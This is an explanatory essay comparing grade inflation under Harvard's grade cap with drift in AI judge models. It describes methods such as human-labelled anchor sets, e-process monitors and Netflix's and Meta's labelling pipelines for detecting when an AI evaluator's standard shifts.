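### Small and selective courses

*Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), a Harvard Crimson editorial, objects that a common grading standard is not the same as a common distribution of grades. Students in Mathematics 55, a very advanced course, arrive exceptionally well prepared, so the best 20% compete with classmates who might easily be the best in another course. The same is true of the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra, which selects its members by audition and rehearses sometimes for eight hours a week or more.

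The subcommittee replied that each course gets four extra A's because small courses often attract advanced and motivated students. It also proposed letting the harder of two similar courses take some of the other's allowance of A's. Courses that don't suit the cap can use satisfactory/unsatisfactory grading.

The four extra A's are a reasonable answer for a seminar of ten, but they depend on a course's size, not on how selective it is. If 100 undergraduates played in the orchestra for a letter grade, the orchestra could award 24 A's, as many as an introductory lecture of 100 that anyone can join. Percentile ranks add to the problem, because a student in the middle of Mathematics 55 gets the same rank of about 50% as a student in the middle of any other course. Satisfactory/unsatisfactory grading avoids the comparison, but the course then doesn't count towards Harvard honours.

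The cap may also change what instructors reward. In The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026), theatre and music teachers described how they were preparing for it. In those departments, 91% and 83% of undergraduates, respectively, had been getting A's. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre, has added a weekly writing assignment and marks for attendance, punctuality and professionalism, partly because students can see why they lost those marks. He doesn't yet know how to grade someone who performs brilliantly but does badly on the measurable tasks. If such tasks come to decide who gets an A, the cap will reduce the number of A's but also move the standard away from acting. Rewriting a constitution for agreement similarly favoured rules that were easy to check.

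### How far the comparison with AI evaluators goes

Harvard's instructors learned what an A was worth largely from the grades around them, and a new judge model can learn what counts as acceptable from its predecessor's verdicts. In both cases, one generation's practice becomes the next one's norm, and written definitions are loose enough to allow this. Reward models rank answers without setting a pass mark, so a developer might use a similar cap, accepting the top 20% of each new model's answers. The acceptance rate would then stay at 20% whether the answers got better or worse.

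Judge models don't face the pressures over enrolments, tenure and student complaints that can make professors lenient. Developers may prefer a lenient judge for other reasons, such as wanting a new product to score well, but a chain of judges could drift without any such pressure. Harvard's experience is therefore weak evidence about how quickly judge models would drift, or in which direction.

Many of Harvard's instructors also seem to have kept a stricter standard in mind than they applied. They told Claybaugh's office that they were giving grades students hadn't earned, and in the term when her report came out, the share of A's was nearly seven percentage points lower than in the previous academic year. A judge model trained only on lenient verdicts would have no such standard to return to. It would also have no equivalent of the colleagues arriving from other universities, who could see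 at once that Harvard's grades were high.

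## Checking AI judges against fixed human labels

Developers can check each new judge model's standard by having it mark a set of answers that people have already marked, much as testing programmes check their raters.

This matters most when a judge runs continuously, as when a company has a judge model score its chatbot's answers and alerts its engineers if the average score falls. Another company often hosts the judge and can update it without notice, so a falling score can mean either that the chatbot has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Engineers who guess wrong may withdraw a working chatbot or ignore a real fault. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two causes apart.

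### Mixing old answers into the stream

Li's system uses two judges. A cheap model scores every answer, and a stronger model, which costs eight times as much per answer, scores a sample. A main monitor combines their scores to track the product's quality. It keeps a separate record for each topic and each criterion, such as helpfulness or correctness, because a decline in one topic may not show in the overall average.

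Before monitoring starts, the developer also sets aside an anchor set of up to 200 items with human labels. The labels never change, and the developer doesn't use these items to set up the main monitor. At regular intervals, such as every fifth position in the stream, the system picks one anchor at random and has the current strong judge score it again. It then calculates

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

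Scores and labels run from 0 to 1, so the gap between them runs from −1 to 1. The formula rescales this gap to between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the judge and the person agree. The *baseline* is the average of g over all the anchors for the judge in use at the start. If that judge scores 0.1 higher than people on average, the baseline is 0.55, and the average stays there as long as the judge doesn't change.

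Changes in the chatbot cannot affect g, because the anchors are old answers with old labels. If the average moves away from the baseline and stays there, the judge has changed.

### Evidence that adds up

Engineers want to know about a change as soon as possible, so they check the results after every new anchor. Repeating an ordinary significance test this way makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 64% chance of giving at least one when run on 20 independent batches of data. Li repeated a test at the 5% level on the latest results after each new observation, which he describes as the usual industry practice. This gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

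Li's monitor uses an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that people can check at any time without inflating the rate of false alarms. It works like a gambler who bets that the judge has changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each anchor multiplies it by

e = 1 + λ × (baseline − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the system chooses using only earlier anchors and caps so that e is never negative. The bet wins when the judge becomes stricter. A second bet, with g and the baseline swapped, wins when the judge becomes more lenient.

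If the judge hasn't changed, g equals the baseline on average, so e averages 1 and the bet is fair. In a fair game, a gambler's chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. The mathematician Jean Ville published this result in 1939.

The monitor raises an alarm when any gambler's money reaches

2R / α

where R is the number of qualities the judge scores and α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With five qualities and an α of 10%, the threshold is 100. There are ten gamblers, two for each quality, and each has at most a 1% chance of a false win, which adds up to at most 10%.

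Suppose the baseline is 0.5, the bet is 2, and the judge becomes 0.15 points stricter on every anchor. Then g falls by 0.075, so each anchor multiplies the gambler's money by 1.15. The money passes 100 at the 33rd anchor, or after 165 items if every fifth item is an anchor. If the judge instead becomes 0.07 points more lenient, the gambler betting on leniency needs 69 anchors, or 345 items. Real monitors take longer because scores vary between anchors and the system has to learn how much to bet.

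### A worse product or a changed judge

A stricter judge can also set off the main monitor, because the monitor relies on that judge's scores. So when the main monitor raises an alarm, Li's system waits for a set number of further items, the *guard window*, to check whether the anchors trigger an alarm too.

| Main monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change |
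| No alarm | Alarm | The judge changed |
| Alarm | No alarm by the end of the guard window | The product got worse |
| Alarm | Alarm before the end of the guard window | The judge changed |

The last verdict can hide a real decline in the product. Li accepts this because a changed judge's scores are not reliable evidence about the product until someone recalibrates the judge.

The verdict also doesn't show which judge was better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successively larger Qwen3 judges and successive MiniMax releases, and found a robust improvement only from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

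### How long detection takes

Li tested the system on 1,498 chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset, which people had rated on five qualities, and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, which people had rated on four. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and Li repeated each test 60 times. The original strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The judge changed in one of three ways. In some runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and gave slightly higher scores on nearly every quality. In others, the same model got stricter instructions, including to choose the lower score when torn between two. Li also simulated a change by lowering the scores by 0.25, with some noise. The results below are for 200 anchors, with one at every fifth position.

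| Change to the judge | Items | Runs in which the anchors detected it | Median delay, in items | Anchors scored during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | Answers | 97% | 498 | About 100 |
| | Summaries | 83% | 555 | About 111 |
| Stricter instructions | Answers | 97% | 370 | About 74 |
| | Summaries | 100% | 205 | About 41 |
| Artificial fall of 0.25 | Answers | 97% | 120 | About 24 |
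| | Summaries | 100% | 140 | About 28 |

The anchors raised a false alarm in 3% of runs without any change. A classical detector that Li calibrated on 60 unchanged streams also gave few false alarms, but it detected the more lenient model in only 8% of runs on the answers and 40% on the summaries.

With a delay of 498 items, a service that handles 300,000 items a week would detect the change in under 20 minutes, while one that handles 50 a day would take ten days.

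The stricter instructions were the hardest test of whether the system could identify the right cause, because they also lowered the main monitor's scores. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the product. With a guard window of 300 items, the system correctly reported a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and in all 120 on the summaries. With a window of 50, it did so in 91 runs on the answers and 115 on the summaries.

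The anchor monitor must also keep up with the main one. With only 50 anchors, one at every twentieth position, and a guard window of 50, the system wrongly blamed the product for the artificial change in 48 of 60 runs on the answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries. Engineers would have looked for a product fault that didn't exist. The full version avoids most of these mistakes but costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything, and it still missed a real decline in the product in 17 of 60 runs on the answers.

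A more lenient judge can't trigger a false alarm about the product, because the main monitor flags only falling scores. But it can hide a real decline by raising the scores, and then only the judge's results on the human-labeled anchors can give a warning.

### What the anchor average can miss

Li's experiments involve one sudden change, not a slow drift over many generations. The method should still help with slow drift if the developer keeps the original baseline, because changes that are too small to detect one at a time add up. If the developer resets the baseline after every update to stop the alarm, the method has the same weakness as checking an exam against only the most recent test.

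The anchors also measure only how far the judge has moved from its own starting point. If the first judge favoured long answers, the baseline includes that preference, and the check will not flag a later judge for sharing it.

As with exam marks, the average can also stay nearly the same while individual scores change a lot. In Li's data, the more lenient model's verbosity scores averaged 0.07 higher than the old judge's, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.46. A judge that became stricter on technical questions and more lenient on creative ones could leave the average unchanged. Li pooled the 200 anchors across topics because splitting them would leave too few for each topic.

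*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends using anchors to find out what kind of change has happened. Before a new judge goes into use, the developer collects about 200 scores on anchors and asks three questions:

1. Does the new judge still give different scores to different items? If not, the developer should not use it.
2. Has the order of the items changed by more than it does when the same judge scores them twice? If so, the developer needs to rescore the old items.
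3. Has only the general level of the scores moved? If so, a conversion from old scores to new ones is enough.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific and sensible. Its predecessor had not done this. Checking only the average score would have suggested that the new version was just more lenient.

An anchor set full of clear cases can exaggerate a change in strictness. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of anchors that included proposals chosen for being clean or flawed. On ordinary proposals, the difference was 0.11, small enough to be chance.

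If a developer knows when a judge changed, a much smaller check may be enough. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied how 12 judge models marked 2,377 student essays. The average mark changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Having both models mark the same 20 essays revealed four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. Correcting the level of the scores with human marks for some of the essays reduced a false 133-point fall in a group's average to 0.1 points, but the judges still disagreed about individual essays. One provider withdrew a judge partway through the study, so developers should store the old judge's scores on the anchors in case they can't run that judge again.

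### Companies that keep adding human labels

Netflix uses judge models to check the short messages that explain why it recommends a title. According to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, the company began with about 900 explanations that people had labelled as passes or fails. Slightly more than half were fails, a much higher share than among the explanations the system produced. The set included examples that writing experts made to show particular faults, and others close to the line between pass and fail.

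During its online tests, Netflix added about 300 labelled explanations a week. At least three people judged each one, and the majority decided. The weekly sample included explanations that the judge had passed at once, passed after revision and rejected, with extra weight on new titles. Netflix compared the judge and each rater with the majority labels, and required

judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of raters' scores

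Suppose three raters score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in an easy week, so the judge needs at least 0.88. In a harder week, they score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and the judge needs only 0.75. The lower threshold is fair if the items really were harder, but the threshold also falls if the raters become careless or start to read the rules differently from one another.

The judge's agreement with its raters stayed above the limit throughout a five-week test, so the automatic retuning never started. Their shared standard may still have changed, because Netflix's experts rewrote the guidelines for both the raters and the judge when the weekly reviews revealed a recurring problem. Changing both sets of guidelines together leaves the agreement intact, so only labels from before the change could show how far the standard had moved.

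*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta for checking AI agents that answer businesses' customers. A person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the AI judge's verdict. If the two agree, that label stands. If not, a more skilled reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasons, then decides. The best annotators audit some of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

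The reviewed decisions go into a reference set that Meta keeps renewing. Meta uses this set to test its raters, sometimes by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. It tests each new version of the judge on a separate, fixed set that experts have agreed on.

Luo and Gao measure a judge by its *net detection rate*:

net detection rate = share of faulty conversations flagged − share of sound conversations flagged

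A judge can be scored by the share of faulty cases it flags minus the share of fault-free cases it flags, so a judge that flags at random scores 0. If a judge scores 0.55 and its error rates stay constant, a real 10-point increase in faults appears as a 5.5-point increase. Meta's judges had been in use for over a year when the first audit against human labels gave a score of −0.022 for faults that were the model's own, although other measures of the judges had looked acceptable. The score rose to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55 over three later audits. The improvement is encouraging, but the guidelines, judges, rater training and audit samples all changed in the same period, so the cause is unclear.

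Blind first review prevents the judge's verdict from influencing the first label. But the second reviewers, who decide the hardest cases, see the judge's reasons, so not all of the reference set is independent. Late in the study, the human reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audit's. Luo and Gao conclude that the reviewers' accuracy had become impossible to measure, not that it was perfect.

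### Revising the judge's instructions

When a judge stops agreeing with people, developers can rewrite its instructions instead of replacing the model. In PromptOps, Kleinkop and colleagues tested this on 500-turn streams of customer conversations with shopping chatbots, with human scores from 1 to 5. The mix of scores changed abruptly after the 214th turn.

One method, which rewrote only the scoring rubric, shows the risk of fitting a judge too closely to recent cases. On one type of stream, a GPT-5.4 nano judge's average error rose from 0.37 points shortly before the change to 0.66 shortly after it. The 0.66 error was about 12% higher than the same model's error with its original instructions. By the end of the stream, the error had fallen to 0.52.

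In this test, the system revised the instructions at fixed points. Revising them instead whenever the average error over the latest 20 items reached 0.4 lowered the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. Kleinkop and colleagues tried only a few settings, and the human scores arrived immediately, which would rarely happen in a real product.

Recalibration restores a judge's agreement with whoever supplies the labels. If those people have become more lenient, the judge learns their leniency and its error falls. Testing the revised judge on the anchors as well would reveal the shift, as long as the developer never used the anchors to write the judge's instructions.

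### Stale anchors and contaminated replacements

Frozen labels can become wrong. Suppose a shop allowed returns within 30 days when people labelled the anchors, and has since cut this to 14. An old answer that promises 30 days is still labelled a pass in the anchor set. A judge that applies the new policy correctly fails that answer, so the anchor check wrongly flags the judge. Li acknowledges this problem and suggests relabelling the anchors from time to time, but does not specify how.

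The anchor items can go out of date too. If chatbots start to write a new kind of answer, the judge's assessments of those answers could drift without changing its assessments of the anchor items.

Anchors can also leak into a judge's training data. HelpSteer2 is a public dataset for training reward models, so a future judge may have learned the labels Li would use to check it. Suppose a judge's scores matched human labels on average, and a new version has memorised the labels of 30% of the anchors but become 0.07 points more lenient on everything else. The anchors would then show a shift of only 0.049, or no shift if the new version had memorised all of them.

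Renewing the anchors solves these problems but can bring the drift into the reference set. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), two researchers built a reference set by reviewing 300 patient messages. They reported the result as changes to labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which they kept 62% and revised 38%. If they could see the model's labels, they may have kept some that they would not have chosen alone. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people were about twice as likely to choose GPT-4's labels after seeing them.

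Suppose a judge's pass mark has drifted from 70 to 60, while people who don't see its verdicts still use 70. The frozen anchors show a gap of 10 points. If new labellers see the judge's verdicts and move halfway towards them, the new anchors have a pass mark of 65 and show a gap of only 5. If the developer also resets the baseline to the current judge, the measured drift falls to zero.

### Renewing anchors without losing the old standard

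One safeguard is to have the new labellers rescore some of the old anchors. The rescored sample has to be large. Suppose the new labellers rescore 100 old anchors and change ten fails to passes and four passes to fails. They seem to be 6 points more lenient, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the difference could be chance. With 400 anchors and the same proportions, the interval runs from about 2 to 10 points.

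If each anchor set overlaps only with the one before, the uncertainty grows with every renewal. With 400 shared anchors each time, the standard error is about 1.8 points after one renewal and about 5.8 after ten. Keeping some of the first anchors permanently would allow a direct comparison with the original labels. The developer would have to exclude them from all training and tuning and rarely send them to the judge, since anyone who runs the judge could store them.

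Comparing old and new labellers on the same items can show that they differ, but not why. The new labellers may have learned a bias, or the policy may have changed. Recording the reasons for the original labels would help people decide which ones to correct. The developer could then report results under both the old and the corrected labels.

Labellers can also work without AI. Hiding the judge's verdict is not enough if labellers have already learned its bias, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. People who have never worked with the judge or its assistant would be safer, but they will become harder to find as more experts use AI in their work.

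It also helps to separate the people who set the standard from those who apply it. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts write the standards, and a largely different group of experts labels the answers. A senior expert settles each disagreement, and the team revises any standard that causes repeated disagreements. Revisions make labels more consistent, but they can also shift the standard, so the team needs to keep the old version.

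Fixed human labels show that a judge has drifted, but the developer still has to restore the old version, retrain the judge on human labels or accept the new standard. In the chain of strict and lenient evaluators, taking a quarter of the verdicts from the original human raised the long-run chance of a strict evaluator from 30% to 49%, so even regular human labels may bring back only part of the original standard.

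Developers can also check a judge against outcomes, as with the rater's preferences for hedging and headings. Netflix compared members who saw judge-approved explanations with members who saw none. Those who saw them watched slightly more titles that were new to them (0.2%), and slightly more of their sessions ended in finding something to watch (0.3%). This is evidence that the explanations were useful, but it doesn't show whether the judge's pass mark was right, because no group saw explanations approved by a stricter or more lenient judge. Netflix could compare such groups to choose a pass mark, although detecting such small effects takes a great many members. Viewing figures are also a poor measure of qualities such as whether a message is offensive.

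### When people are no better than the judge

Anchors usually depend on the assumption that people judge better than the model, which may not be true for every task. In Meta's final audit, the judges had a net detection rate of 0.686 for faults caused by missing business information, compared with 0.553 for people working with the judge's help. The comparison has no confidence intervals, but a model could plausibly do better than a person at tasks like checking an answer against a long catalogue.

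Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, experts label 80% of the anchors correctly, and a judge's errors are independent of theirs. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with the experts on 74% of the anchors, and one that is right 95% of the time agrees on 77%. But a judge that has learned to copy the experts, mistakes included, agrees on 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time. Choosing judges by their agreement with the experts would select the least accurate of the three.

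Fixed human labels can show that an AI judge has changed even if some of the labels are wrong, because the comparison requires only that the labels stay the same. But they can't show whether the change is an improvement. If a new judge disagrees with the labels more often, it may have got worse, or it may have stopped repeating the human experts' mistakes.

Developers can test whether experts still improve on a model by recording the experts' answers before and after they see the model's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could keep or change their own. When the correct answers are known, researchers can compare the physician alone, the model alone and the physician with the model's help. If the physicians' final answers are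 no better than the model's, their labels add little as a measure of quality, and a label that someone can confirm later, such as a diagnosis from a biopsy, is more useful.

Many judgments can't be confirmed this way. Whether a reply to a frightened patient is kind enough depends on what people value. Even if a model predicts experts' labels better than another expert could, that does not show the experts are wrong. For these qualities, people's labels are part of what defines a good answer, so developers need to decide whose labels count before they choose the anchors.
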